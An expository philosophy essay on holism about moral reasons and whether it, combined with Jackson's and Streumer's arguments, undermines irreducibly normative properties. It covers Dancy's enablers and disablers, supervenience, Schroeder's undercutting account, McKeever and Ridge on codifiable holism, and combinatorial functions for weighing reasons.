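# Holism about reasons and the case against irreducibly normative properties

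## Normative reasons, normative properties and the argument in outline

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are about and what, if anything, makes them true. One of its disputes concerns holism about reasons, the claim that a fact which counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it, or not count at all, in another. Some philosophers infer from holism that rightness is a property no description in non-moral terms could capture. Others argue, on separate grounds, that if there is a property of rightness, a description in non-moral terms must be able to capture it. Anyone who accepts both conclusions has to say that there is no such property. Moral realists, who hold that some acts really are right and others really are wrong, therefore have to find a fault in at least one of the two arguments.

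A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an act, a belief or an attitude, whether or not it moves anyone. If Maya has borrowed a book from Tom, the fact that she borrowed it is a reason for her to give it back. She has this reason even if she has forgotten the loan. If she remembers it but visits Tom only because she hopes to get dinner, her hope explains the visit, but the loan is still a reason for it. Reasons for belief work in the same way. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*, use the example of a hunt: if the quarry went left or right, and it did not go right, there is reason to conclude that it went left, whatever the hunter concludes.

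Every reason has a valence, which is positive if it counts for the act and negative if it counts against it, and a weight, which is how much it counts. Suppose Tom needs the book for an exam tomorrow. That is another reason with positive valence, and a heavy one. A blizzard outside is a reason with negative valence, and it may outweigh the other two. Weighing is a metaphor here. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, describes a man choosing between two apartments who lists the pros and cons of each and decides how much each item matters. He can do this without assigning numbers or adding them up.

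Berker then describes a three-level picture of morality that particularists and many other philosophers take for granted. The underlying level consists of facts about the non-normative properties of the acts open to someone, for example that one act would return the book to Tom and another would leave it on Maya's shelf. The contributory level consists of facts about reasons, which are facts about which of those properties count for or against each act, and how heavily. The overall level consists of facts about which acts are right and which are wrong. The facts about reasons hold in virtue of the non-normative facts, and the facts about rightness hold in virtue of the facts about reasons.

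A simple utilitarian theory fits this picture. Bringing about pleasure is always a reason for an act, and bringing about pain is always a reason against it. The weight of each reason is proportional to the amount of pleasure or pain, and the right act is the one with the highest total of pleasure minus pain.

Holists object to the word "always". Suppose it turns out that Tom stole the book. Then, according to the particularists whose example Berker reports, the fact that Maya borrowed it from him is no reason at all to return it to him (Berker himself qualifies this verdict with "allegedly"). On their view, this case differs from the blizzard, where the loan still counts in favour of going but the weather outweighs it. Holism is usually used to defend particularism, the claim that no finite set of exceptionless principles captures the moral truths.

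### Normative and descriptive properties

The argument is about properties, which philosophers usually approach through the predicates that ascribe them. "Is right", "is wrong" and "is a reason" are normative predicates. "Is a table", "is made of wood" and "causes pain" are descriptive predicates, since they contain no normative vocabulary. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) defines a property as normative if and only if a normative predicate can non-accidentally ascribe it, and as descriptive if and only if a descriptive predicate can non-accidentally ascribe it.

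"Non-accidentally" means that the predicate ascribes that property in every context of utterance in which it keeps its meaning. The predicate "has the property that I am currently thinking about" contains no normative word, yet a speaker who is thinking about wrongness can use it to ascribe wrongness. Without the requirement of non-accidental ascription, wrongness would therefore count as a descriptive property.

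A property might meet both definitions, since a normative predicate and a descriptive predicate might ascribe the same property, just as "the tallest person in the room" and "the oldest person in the room" may pick out the same woman. An irreducibly normative property is a normative property that is not identical to any descriptive property. "Descriptive" does not mean the same as "natural". McNaughton and Rawling point out that someone who identifies rightness with being commanded by God has picked out a property that no science studies, but that a predicate free of normative words can ascribe. Critics think this definition of a descriptive property is too broad. In their view, a property is descriptive only if the things that have it resemble one another in some descriptive way, and it is not enough that some descriptive predicate is true of them all.

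The ordinary fact that Maya borrowed the book is distinct from the fact that her having borrowed it is a reason for her to return it. McNaughton and Rawling agree that reasons themselves are descriptive facts and hold that only the further fact, that something is a reason, is irreducibly normative. So pointing out that we cite ordinary facts about loans and headaches as reasons does not settle whether normative properties can be reduced.

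Philosophers divide over whether there are normative properties and what they are like. Four positions matter for the argument.

Non-reductive realism is the view that normative properties exist and are not descriptive. Streumer calls it robust realism, and Elson (2019), in *Can Streumer Simply Avoid Supervenience?*, treats it as a major competitor to Streumer's own view.

Reductive realism is the view that normative properties exist and are descriptive. A utilitarian who thinks that being right simply is maximising happiness is a reductive realist. So is someone who thinks that rightness is some descriptive property too complicated to write down.

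The error theory is the view that normative judgements ascribe normative properties and that no such properties exist. In *Unbelievable Errors*, Streumer (2017) defends a version that covers reasons for belief as well as morality and entails that every normative judgement is false.

Non-cognitivism, whose recent forms are usually called expressivism, is the view that normative judgements are not beliefs that ascribe properties. On this view, to judge that lying is wrong is to have an attitude such as disapproval towards lying, or to issue something like a prescription against it.

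### Supervenience

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts a claim about how the normative depends on the descriptive. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. Supervenience is the claim that two possible worlds exactly alike descriptively are exactly alike normatively. In symbols, where D(w) is everything descriptive about a world w and N(w) is everything normative about it:

for all worlds w and w*, if D(w) = D(w*), then N(w) = N(w*).

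Supervenience implies that if two worlds match in every descriptive detail, including the conversation in which Tom lent Maya the book and the weather on the day she returns it, her act cannot be right in one and wrong in the other. But acts that differ descriptively can both be right. Returning a book and pulling a child out of a pond, for example, have little in common descriptively.

Holists can accept supervenience even though they think that a loan can be a reason in one case and no reason in another. McNaughton and Rawling give the example of a woman who enjoys walking the fells, the open hills of northern England. Normally her enjoyment is a reason for her to go. Perhaps it is no reason, or even a reason against going, if she enjoys walking there only because she believes that it destroys habitat. But the two cases then differ descriptively, in what she believes and why she enjoys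 herself. The two cases of Tom's book also differ descriptively, since in one of them he took it from a shop without paying. Jonathan Dancy, whom Berker describes as perhaps the most prominent particularist, affirmed in 1993 that anything exactly similar to a given object in natural respects must share its moral properties, although McNaughton and Rawling note that he tentatively took this back two years later.

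Supervenience guarantees some exceptionless generalisations about right and wrong. For example, an act like Maya's has the same moral status as hers in any world that fits a complete description of her world. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) records broad agreement, among both defenders and opponents of moral principles, that such generalisations are not moral principles. They contain too much irrelevant detail and explain nothing. A particularist can therefore accept all of them.

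It is harder to explain why supervenience is true. The philosopher Simon Blackburn challenged realists to say why moral facts can't vary on their own if they are something over and above the descriptive facts. Reductive realists have a short answer, because they think there is only one set of properties. McNaughton and Rawling, who are non-reductive realists, reply that a person's reasons are among her descriptive circumstances, so what she has reason to do can change only when her circumstances do. It is debatable whether this explains the connection or restates it, but it does at least clarify how a non-reductive realist understands it.

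Several philosophers have recently challenged supervenience, and Streumer answers them in *Standing up for supervenience* (2023). He argues that the consequences of denying supervenience are much harder to believe than the denial of key premises in these challenges. The dispute matters because Elson is right that Frank Jackson's argument against irreducibly normative properties depends on supervenience. Without supervenience, the fourth step of the argument below loses its usual support.

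### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the combined argument is short.

1. Reasons are holistic: a feature that is a reason in one context may have the opposite valence, or be no reason, in another.
2. If reasons are holistic, then right acts share no descriptive pattern.
3. If right acts share no descriptive pattern, then rightness is not a descriptive property.
4. If there is a property of rightness, it is a descriptive property.
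5. So there is no property of rightness.

Utilitarianism, for example, is incompatible with the second and third steps. If it were true, right acts would share a descriptive pattern, because each would produce the greatest available balance of pleasure over pain, and that pattern would be an obvious candidate for what rightness is. A holist thinks that pleasure is sometimes no reason for an act (the standard example is a man's pleasure in torturing a cat), and expects every other candidate to fail in the same way.

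Steps 1 to 3 do not threaten realism on their own. Together they imply that rightness is not a descriptive property, which non-reductive realists already believe. The philosophers who developed these ideas mostly welcomed the result. Berker takes the whole debate about particularism to rest on the assumption that moral realism is true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contemporary particularism grew up alongside a revival of non-naturalism, the view that moral properties are not natural ones. The argument threatens realism only when step 4 is added, because if rightness would have to be descriptive in order to exist, and it is not descriptive, then it does not exist.

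Even step 5 does not establish the error theory. Non-cognitivists can agree that there is no property of rightness, at least in the realist sense of "property", and still condemn liars, because they think condemnation does not ascribe such a property. To conclude from step 5 that "Maya's act is right" is false, one must add that the judgement does ascribe a property. The argument also concerns only rightness. Extending it to every normative property requires repeating it for wrongness, goodness and the property of being a reason. The last case affects the argument's starting point, because if nothing is a reason, holism can only be a claim about how reasons would behave if there were any.

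The first three steps come mainly from Dancy and other particularists, whose signature claim is holism. Step 2 owes much to John McDowell, who argued that however long a list one makes of the things to which a moral term applies, there may be no way of grouping just those things together in non-moral terms. Philosophers usually call this shapelessness. According to Vayrynen (2014), in *Shapelessness in context*, many philosophers accept it and believe that it bears on both particularism and naturalism, though he doubts that it has anything in particular to do with being evaluative.

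But not every particularist rests the case for irreducibility on the missing pattern. McNaughton and Rawling would still hold that normative facts are irreducible if it turned out that people have reason to do exactly what increases happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns against assuming that particularism and non-naturalism go together. G. E. Moore was a non-naturalist who defended moral principles, and a particularist might be a naturalist who thinks that a natural feature of the case always grounds the reason, but that no law connects features of that kind with reasons.

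Step 4 comes from Jackson, whose *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) supports it by joining the complete descriptions of every possible right act into one enormous "or" statement, and from Streumer, who extends the claim to all normative properties. Jackson does not draw the sceptical conclusion. He is a reductive realist, who thinks that rightness exists and is descriptive, so he has to resist the argument earlier, at steps 2 and 3. Against step 2, he, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that moral language does depend on descriptive patterns. They stress how moral judgement follows descriptive information. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong; we learn that breaking it saved a life and think it right; we learn that many more people died as a result and think it wrong again. This example would not by itself trouble a holist,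 because the promise may count against the act throughout, whether or not other considerations outweigh it. Against step 3, as McNaughton and Rawling report, Jackson allows that a property could be descriptive and still show no pattern from the descriptive point of view, in which case finding no pattern would not prove that rightness is irreducible.

This last reply shows where the argument is most likely to fail. The argument is valid only if "descriptive property" means the same in steps 3 and 4. On Streumer's definition, a property is descriptive if some descriptive predicate ascribes it. If infinitely long predicates count, a shapeless list is enough, which makes step 4 easier to defend but makes step 3 look false. His critics use the term more strictly, requiring the property's instances to resemble one another descriptively. In that sense, step 3 is close to a truism, but step 4 needs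 support. A defender of the whole argument has to find a single sense in which both steps are true.

Dancy rejects step 4. According to *Why There Really Are No Irreducibly Normative Properties* (Streumer 2013), Dancy thinks that there are irreducibly normative properties, Jackson has argued that there are none, and Streumer has defended Jackson's argument against Dancy's objection without convincing him.

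Streumer also concludes that there are no normative properties, but he does not rely on holism. In *Are normative properties descriptive properties?*, Streumer (2011) argues that if normative properties were identical to descriptive ones, it would be possible to say which descriptive properties they are. He argues that Jackson's method for doing this fails, that the objections to it show the task to be impossible, and hence that normative properties are not descriptive. He then combines this with Jackson's argument against irreducibly normative properties to reach the same conclusion as step 5. The claim that nobody could say which descriptive properties they are plays the role that holism and shapelessness play in steps 1 to 3. A realist who refutes step 4 therefore answers both arguments, but refuting holism does not answer Streumer's.

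## Holism: how a reason can change with its context

Jonathan Dancy defends holism in *Ethics without Principles* (2004), and *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a handout from a Harvard seminar, states his thesis exactly. Take any non-normative property that gives someone a reason for or against an act in some possible circumstance. If holism is true, there is also a possible circumstance in which that property has the opposite valence or gives no reason. Let v(F, C) be the valence of property F in circumstance C, with +1 for a reason in favour, −1 for a reason against and 0 for no reason. Then:

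for every F and C, if v(F, C) ≠ 0, there is a possible circumstance C* in which F is present and v(F, C*) ≠ v(F, C).

Holism is a claim about possible circumstances, so what has actually happened can't refute it. Even if pain has counted against every act that caused it, holism is true of pain as long as there could be an act whose painfulness doesn't count against it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, holism also presupposes that reasons can recur. If Maya's reason for returning the book were so specific that it could apply in only one case, it would make no sense to ask whether it keeps its valence in others.

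According to the opposing view, atomism, anything that is a reason in one place is a reason with the same valence wherever it occurs. Holists differ in how much they claim. Dancy's original claim covers every reason, even "thick" moral properties such as cruelty, which both describe and evaluate an act. On his view, the cruelty of an act may sometimes not count against it. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, exempt a few reasons, such as the fact that an act would cause someone undeserved harm. Garrett Cullity, in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), claims only that some descriptive features vary in valence, and he thinks that others do not.

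It is not obvious how strong a version of holism the argument against normative properties needs. We could not tell which acts are right from a single descriptive feature with a fixed valence, since other reasons could outweigh it. But the more such features there are, the less ground we have for expecting right acts to have nothing descriptive in common.

### Reasons, enablers and intensifiers

Dancy explains the variation by separating reasons from other facts that bear on them. Reasons that count for an act are favourers, and reasons that count against it are disfavourers. An enabler makes another fact a reason without being part of that reason. A disabler prevents another fact from being a reason. Intensifiers make a reason stronger, and attenuators make it weaker.

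The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates these roles with a joke. The fact that a remark would be funny is a reason to make it. The audience's readiness to enjoy it is an enabler, because without that readiness its funniness would be no reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, that may disable the reason altogether. If the mood in the room is too gloomy, that intensifies the reason by making funniness matter more, though the gloom does not favour any particular remark.

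These roles can stack, so there can be disablers of enablers and attenuators of intensifiers. The Harvard handout adds "flippers", facts that turn what would have been a reason for an act into a reason against it.

Disabling a reason is different from outweighing it. If the blizzard keeps Maya at home, she probably owes Tom a phone call. If Tom stole the book, on Dancy's view she owes him no apology for keeping it.

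Holism depends on this division of roles. Suppose Tom's entitlement to the book were part of Maya's reason instead of an enabler. Her reason would then be that she borrowed the book from someone entitled to it. If Tom turns out to be a thief, that reason has not changed valence, because Maya never had it. The atomist and the holist can therefore agree about when Maya has a reason and disagree only about what the reason is.

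*Reason Holism, Individuation, and Embeddedness* argues against this division, claiming that a feature cannot keep its status as a reason when separated from its context, including its enablers. A holist can grant that the loan would not be a reason without the enabler. Similarly, a man cannot be a husband without a spouse, but his spouse is not part of him, and we can identify him without mentioning her. The objection works only if everything a reason's status depends on is part of the reason, which the holist denies.

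### Three test cases

The stolen book is a case of disabling. In Dancy's own version, the lender stole the book from a library. Most people agree that the borrower has no duty to return it to the thief, but this verdict alone does not support holism, because a strong reason to return the book to the library would explain it too. The holist must also judge that the loan gives the borrower no reason at all to return the book to the thief. One way to test this is to suppose that the library has closed and its owners are dead. If the loan still gave the borrower some reason, there should now be more reason to give the book to the thief than not to. Some people may feel that there is, and they should then think that the theft outweighed the loan all along.

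Pleasure is normally a reason for doing something, but the pleasure of torturing a cat is supposed to be a case of reversal. (In Dancy's own, milder example, Little Joe squishes worms for fun in the rain.) Dancy thinks the pleasure is a reason against the torture, which is worse because the torturer enjoys it. A hedonistic utilitarian disagrees. She thinks that pleasure always counts in favour, but that the cat's agony far outweighs it here. If two men cause identical agony, one with delight and the other with indifference, her view implies that the delighted man's act is slightly better, because it produces more pleasure. She can soften this by saying that his delight shows he is a worse man, and that we mistake our horror at him for a judgement about his act.

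That explanation may work for the cat example, but it helps little with the stolen book, where nobody's character is in question. Many people will agree that the torturer's pleasure does not count in favour of the act. The claim that it counts against the act is stronger, and holism about pleasure does not require it. Someone who accepts only the weaker claim is still a holist, because they think pleasure counts in favour of an act in some cases but not in this one.

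In Dancy's example about belief, the fact that something looks red to you is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same fact is a reason to believe that the thing is blue, and so a reason against believing that it is red. The reversal is clearer here than in the cat example, and feelings about cruelty don't affect the verdict. But according to the handout, some epistemologists would say that the red appearance still supports the belief that the thing is red, and that an inference from what you know about the drug outweighs it. Many more would say that facts about how things look are not the basic reasons in such cases.

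Since 2000 Dancy has relied less on moral examples and more on a comparison with other areas. He says that nobody ever thought of denying holism about reasons for belief, and that nobody seriously debates it about ordinary practical reasons. Everyone also accepts that a metaphor can be telling in one poem and trite in another. He finds it incredible that moral reasons should have a different logic from these, especially since no one has managed to say what distinguishes moral reasons from others.

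According to the handout, the drug case may not be representative. It is much harder to describe a situation in which whatever gives you reason to believe that 1 + 2 = 3, or that you exist, becomes a reason against believing it. If some reasons for belief never change with context, the comparison between reasons for belief and moral reasons supports only the claim that moral reasons can vary, and a few of them might never do so.

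### Whether the reason is larger than it looks

Most critics of these examples accept the verdicts but say that Dancy has stated only part of the reason. On their view, Maya's full reason is that she borrowed the book from its rightful owner, and the full reason for going to the cinema is that the film would give non-sadistic pleasure. They argue that reasons stated in full keep the same valence in every context.

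Dancy replies that the reason need not be complicated in this way, and that once the process starts it is hard to stop. The critic must add every enabler, then every enabler of an enabler, then the absence of every disabler. The "full reason" ends up containing nearly everything about the situation, and a principle built from it is useless to anyone deciding what to do. According to the handout, the process probably doesn't go that far, since it is difficult to think of more than three or four candidates for addition in any of Dancy's cases. Dancy can still claim that nothing guarantees a stopping point. But that shows only that the nature of reasons does not require them to be invariant, which is weaker than the definition he began with. If some are invariant, Dancy says, that is "not because they are reasons but because of their specific content".

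Very large reasons have another problem. Maya goes to Tom's house because she borrowed his book. She doesn't think about the fact that Tom owns the book, or that he lent it without being threatened. If her reason includes those facts, it is doubtful that she ever acts for it.

Cullity develops this thought into an argument for variable reasons. A normative reason must be something that could motivate a rational person who knew the facts. To say what motivates someone is to say how she explains the act to herself, and explanations leave out whatever is normal. If the trees next to a vineyard never flower before the grape harvest, we don't explain this year's bird damage by saying that they failed to flower, even if flowers would have kept the birds away. Similarly, when there is nothing sinister about an evening at the pub, my reason for going is that I would enjoy it. Perhaps I would have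 had no reason to go if the enjoyment had been malicious, but it doesn't follow that the absence of malice is part of my reason.

Cullity uses this against an argument from Joseph Raz, who holds that value is intelligible, meaning that where two cases differ in value, something must explain the difference. Holists agree, but they place the explanation outside the reason whose valence varies. Raz objects that this leaves something relevant to evaluating the act outside the reasons for and against it. Cullity answers that it may belong to a different reason. For example, malice is part of the reason against a malicious evening out, even though its absence is not part of the reason for an innocent one.

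An atomist can still reply that we leave things out for convenience when we explain our acts to ourselves. Campbell Brown makes a version of this reply in *The Composition of Reasons* (2013). Someone towing a tall yacht might say "my car won't fit under the bridge" even though the car alone would fit. The property belongs to the car and yacht together, but the driver ascribes it to the part he has in mind. Perhaps we do the same when we say that pleasure is the reason for seeing a film. The property that counts in favour of seeing it would then be giving non-sadistic pleasure, and we mention only the part that stands out.

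This shows that our ordinary way of talking does not settle the matter in favour of either the holist or the atomist. We know that the sentence about the car is false because we can measure the car without the yacht. We have no similar way to check whether pleasure itself or non-sadistic pleasure counts in favour of seeing the film.

In Brown's view, whole reasons are basic. He treats reasons as properties of the options a person chooses between. Reasons can have parts, just as the property of being a Polish astronomer has being Polish and being an astronomer as parts. The whole reason for an option combines all its relevant properties. Brown holds that the weights of whole reasons fix the weights of their parts, because what a person ought to do depends only on how the whole reasons compare. He uses milk to show the problem with starting from the parts. If milk had one fixed weight, and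 the weight of a drink were always the sum of the weights of its ingredients, then milk would improve either both coffee and whisky or neither. But a person can rationally take milk in coffee and drink whisky neat.

Brown thinks that whether this makes milk a holistic reason depends on what we mean by the weight of a part. We might mean the weight it would have alone, which by definition is the same in every context, or the difference it makes when we add it to everything else, which can vary with the context. Brown accepts either meaning as long as nobody confuses them.

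Dancy objects to whole reasons. He argues that if the overall verdict specified a further reason, that reason would change the situation being judged, and we would have to weigh everything again. Brown replies that the whole contains nothing beyond its parts, so weighing it alongside them gives the same result. A holist could accept this reply and keep holism by saying that the difference a feature makes in a situation is what matters when deciding what to do there. It is not clear how much weight the loan of a book would have as a reason on its own, in a world where no one owns or steals anything.

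### Ultimate and invariant reasons

Roger Crisp objects that the holist's examples are not about ultimate reasons. As Cullity reports his argument, each example can be explained simply in terms of the virtues. Doing what you enjoy is sometimes prudent and sometimes cruel, lying is sometimes dishonest and sometimes not, and breaking the law is sometimes unjust and sometimes required by justice. In Crisp's view, prudence, cruelty, dishonesty and justice are the ultimate reasons, and their valence never changes. Enjoyment and illegality seem to change valence only because they are connected with these ultimate reasons in some situations and not in others.

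Something like this is clearly right about some of Dancy's examples. Having done something before is sometimes a reason to do it again and sometimes a reason not to, but presumably only because repeating it would be reassuring in the first case and dull in the second. It is less clear that the point applies to the stolen book. The loan makes returning the book a matter of justice only together with Tom's entitlement to it, so we can treat the loan as a derivative reason only by treating it as part of a larger ground. Crisp's objection then relies on the claim that Dancy has mentioned only part of the reason.

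Cullity replies that rational people don't act on Crisp's ultimate reasons. For example, I go to the pub because I would enjoy it, not because going is prudent, though perhaps I wouldn't go if it were imprudent.

Another reply matters more for the argument against normative properties. "Cruel", "dishonest" and "unjust" are evaluative words. If only the features they describe are reasons that never vary, then descriptive features such as enjoyment still vary as reasons, and premise 1 survives if we restrict it to descriptive features. To refute the restricted premise, an atomist must find ultimate reasons that are descriptive. A hedonist will propose pleasure and pain. The cat example is meant to exclude pleasure. To exclude pain, Dancy offers the case of Satan, who is pained by every right action. Surely his pain is no reason to stop acting rightly. The hedonist will again reply that the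 pain counts but is outweighed.

Cullity thinks it is easy to find a descriptive reason that doesn't vary with context. He says that inflicting suffering on others for your own enjoyment always counts against an act. If harming an evil megalomaniac were the only way to save the world, perhaps you should make him suffer, but you still should not do it for your own enjoyment. The method is to take a feature whose valence varies, pick out a class of cases in which it is bad, and include the agent's motive in the description. Stealing for enjoyment and annoying someone for enjoyment are further examples.

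Cullity combines these fixed reasons with variable ones, which he calls presumptive reasons. A presumptive reason counts in favour of an act unless something undermines it. Enjoyment, promises and other people's reliance on us are presumptive reasons, and they lose their force when directed at something bad, as with a promise to help a swindler. This helps to explain why valence varies. Enjoyment can have good or bad objects, whereas "making others suffer for your own enjoyment" already specifies a bad one.

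The fixed reasons that McNaughton and Rawling accept, such as undeserved harm, are normative. They also notice that a reason can count in both directions at once. On a winter day in Moscow, the cold is a reason to wear a coat, and also a reason not to wear one if you want to impress your hosts. Similarly, if someone threatens to harm several innocent people unless you harm one, the fact that your act would cause undeserved harm counts in favour of it, as a means of preventing more. It still counts against the act too. So a holist who finds a case in which undeserved harm counts in favour has not thereby found one in which it fails to count against. (The notation above, which gives each feature a single valence, ignores this complication.)

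Dancy asks why we should need invariant reasons. McNaughton and Rawling concede that we do not need them for any purpose, but they think that there are some. Dancy, however, has to explain how holism can distinguish causing undeserved pain from the number of leaves on a tree, since on his view either might be a reason in the right circumstances. He answers that some features are default reasons. In his metaphor, they arrive switched on, though circumstances can switch them off. We need an explanation only when undeserved pain does not count against an act, or when the number of leaves is a reason. This distinguishes the two, but it allows circumstances to stop undeserved pain from being a reason, which McNaughton and Rawling deny. Dancy would need to describe a case in which this happens, and the case of the threat is not one.

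### Whether only the weight varies

Mark Schroeder accepts that reasons appear to behave holistically and tries to explain why. In *holism, weight, and undercutting* (Schroeder 2008), he starts with an example from the theory of knowledge. You see a man called Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and run off cackling. You have good reason to believe that Grabit stole a book. But if he has an identical twin whom you can't tell apart from him, many philosophers say that what you saw is no reason to believe that Grabit is the thief. The twin's existence "undercuts" the reason, which means that it stops your evidence from supporting Grabit's guilt without suggesting that he is innocent.

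Schroeder then adds a third identical brother. Concluding that Grabit did it would now be a worse mistake than when he had only one twin. If so, what you saw must have had some weight when there was one twin, or it could not have less now that there are two identical brothers. The philosophers who thought the reason had gone were wrong. The twin only weakened it, which in Dancy's terms makes him an attenuator and not a disabler.

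He attributes the error to the way we talk. An all-knowing being could list endless tiny considerations for and against any act, but people have time for only the weightiest. When we call something a reason, we therefore suggest that it is worth taking into account, and we tend to say "that's no reason" when a reason is just very weak. On this account, a consideration's weight depends on context, but whether it is a reason at all need not.

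Schroeder proposes that a reason's weight depends on context because a reason is weighty if it is correct to give it weight in deliberation, and what is correct depends on further reasons. The existence of Grabit's twin is a reason to give less weight to what you saw. If Grabit's mother tells you that the twin is in Thailand, her statement undercuts that reason, and if she is a notorious liar, that undercuts her statement. Knowing how much a reason weighs therefore requires knowing that no further undercutter exists, just as knowing that all swans are white requires knowing that no black swan exists. General claims of this kind are holistic but not mysterious, and the existence of black swans does not show that generalisations about birds are impossible. Schroeder concludes that the holism of reasons is important but not deep, and that it leaves room for a non-normative account of what it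 is to be a reason.

This explanation fits some of the cases better than others. If n indistinguishable brothers are equally likely to have been at the library, the chance that you saw Grabit is 1/n. Each additional brother weakens the evidence against him, but the chance never reaches zero or becomes negative. So the example shows how a reason can become negligible, but not how it can come to support the opposite conclusion. For the drug that switches colours, Schroeder could adopt the epistemologists' reply that a new reason outweighs an old one. For the cat, he could say that the torturer's pleasure has negligible weight and that its being sadistic is a separate reason against the act. A holist who is confident that the pleasure itself makes the act worse will not accept this.

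It is also unclear whether the argument from the third brother applies to the stolen book. To use it there, we would need a still worse theft that made the loan count for even less. Most people feel that the loan already counts for nothing. But Schroeder predicts that they will feel this way, so the feeling can't be used against him without further argument.

### Holism without particularism

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued that particularism doesn't follow from holism, because the way in which reasons depend on context might itself follow a rule. A toy example makes the point. Let A be the feature that someone says something false, and B the feature that she is playing a game of bluff. Suppose that an act is acceptable when A and B are both present or both absent, and unacceptable otherwise. Writing 1 for present and 0 for absent, there are four cases:

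| A: says something false | B: is playing a game of bluff | Verdict | 1 − A − B + 2AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | acceptable | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | unacceptable | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | unacceptable | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | acceptable | 1 |

The formula 1 − A − B + 2AB gives the correct verdict in every case. A's contribution is the formula's value when A is 1 minus its value when A is 0, which equals 2B − 1. This is −1 outside the game and +1 inside it. So saying something false counts against an act in ordinary conversation and in favour of it during the game, as holism allows, even though one short principle covers all the cases without exception.

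This is only a toy example, because no sensible morality condemns a player for telling the truth during a game of bluff. A more realistic rule condemns falsehood outside the game and permits everything else. Its formula is 1 − A + AB, so falsehood (A) contributes −1 outside the game and 0 inside it. The game therefore disables the reason instead of reversing it. The example avoids the word "lie" because Schroeder suspects that players of the card game Bullshit do not really lie, since they do not really assert anything. He thinks the board game Diplomacy is a better case.

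The example does not depend on inferring A's valence from the difference A makes to the verdict. A particularist might object to that inference, since Dancy thinks it a mistake to define reasons by what would have happened without them. But we can instead stipulate that outside the game a statement's falsehood is a reason against making it, while inside the game it is a reason for making it, and the principle still has no exceptions.

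According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKeever and Ridge find the same structure in Kant. On their reading, the fact that an act would advance someone's happiness counts in its favour when the happiness is consistent with the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, and otherwise carries no weight. This makes Kant a holist about happiness, though he is clearly not a particularist.

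Dancy answers that if holism is true, any exceptionless principles would be "cosmic accidents". Even if a principle fit every case, nothing about reasons would explain why. McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what moral properties are. If being good just is being a pleasure that is not malicious, then pleasure varies in valence, and the principle describing that variation is not an accident, because it follows from what goodness is. Dancy must therefore assume that no such identity holds. That assumption would beg the question in an argument meant to show that normative properties are not descriptive.

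The inference fails in the other direction too. Cullity observes that Crisp and Raz reject both exceptionless principles for reaching moral verdicts and variable reasons, and that Jackson, Pettit and Smith accept principles and are prepared to accept variable reasons. Dancy himself, in *Holism and its Consequences* (2004), considers ways of accepting holism without going as far as particularism.

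The toy example is easy to codify because only one condition affects A, and we know what it is. Real exceptions seem to have exceptions of their own, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* identifies as a main motivation for particularism. The twin might be in Thailand, and his mother might be lying. If such exceptions continued without limit and without any rule, no finite principle could cover them all. But holism does not imply that morality is like this, so particularists need a separate premise. Berker identifies two such premises in their work: that no finite formula captures when a feature gives rise to a reason, and that none captures how the reasons in a situation combine into a verdict.

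## How reasons combine, and whether the notion of a reason survives

What someone ought to do usually depends on several reasons, and weaker reasons can together outweigh the strongest one. In an example from *The Composition of Reasons*, drinking whisky would make you happy, while drinking water would be healthier and cheaper. Your happiness may matter more than either your health or your money, but less than both together. If happiness has a weight of 5 and the other two reasons have weights of 3 each, the reasons for drinking water outweigh the reason for drinking whisky by 6 to 5.

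In this example the weights simply add up. Dancy denies that reasons always combine by addition. Berker attributes to particularists the stronger premise that no finite formula describes how reasons combine, and quotes McNaughton and Rawling, who say that there is "no weighing algorithm". He argues that anyone who accepts both this premise and holism cannot explain what a reason is. If he is right, holism might threaten normative properties in a second way, because the property of being a reason is itself normative.

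### The combinatorial function

The combinatorial function is the mapping from the valences and weights of all the reasons in a situation to the rightness or wrongness of each available act. There is only one such function, even if reasons seem to combine differently in different situations, just as "add the two numbers if both are even, and otherwise multiply them" defines one function with two clauses. If the facts about reasons determine which acts are right, as the three-level picture implies, the combinatorial function exists. Particularists and their opponents disagree about whether anyone could write it down.

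Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, splits this function into two stages. The first assigns each act a total, which measures how strongly the reasons support it. The second compares the totals and yields a verdict, for example that the act with the highest total is right.

The function is additive if each act's total is the weight of the reasons for it minus the weight of the reasons against it. The simple utilitarian theory described earlier has an additive function. On Berker's reading, so does the theory of W. D. Ross, who listed seven basic kinds of moral duty, such as keeping promises. Ross thought that no general rule fixes how much a promise weighs in a given case, but he seems to have held that we add up the weights once we have judged them. Weights can therefore vary from case to case while reasons still combine in a regular way.

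Non-combinatorialism is the claim that the combinatorial function has no finite expression. This is much stronger than denying that the function is additive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes a theory in which each reason has two weights. Its justifying weight measures how good it is at making an act permissible, and its requiring weight measures how good it is at making the alternatives impermissible. An act is permissible if no alternative is supported by reasons whose requiring weight exceeds the justifying weight of the reasons for the act.

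Suppose you can save a child from a fire only by getting badly burned. Suppose also that avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, while saving the child has 100 of each. Saving the child is permissible because its justifying weight of 100 exceeds the requiring weight of 5 for avoiding the burns. Standing by is also permissible, because the justifying weight of 500 for avoiding the burns exceeds the requiring weight of 100 for saving the child. A rule that gives each act a single total and counts only the highest as right could not permit both acts unless their totals were equal. But the theory that permits both can still be stated in one sentence, so a philosopher can reject simple addition without accepting non-combinatorialism.

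### The analogy with forces

Berker introduces his argument with an analogy from physics. In Newton's theory, the gravitational pull between two particles depends only on their masses and the distance between them. Other particles make no difference to it, and the total force on a particle is the sum of the individual pulls, taking their directions into account.

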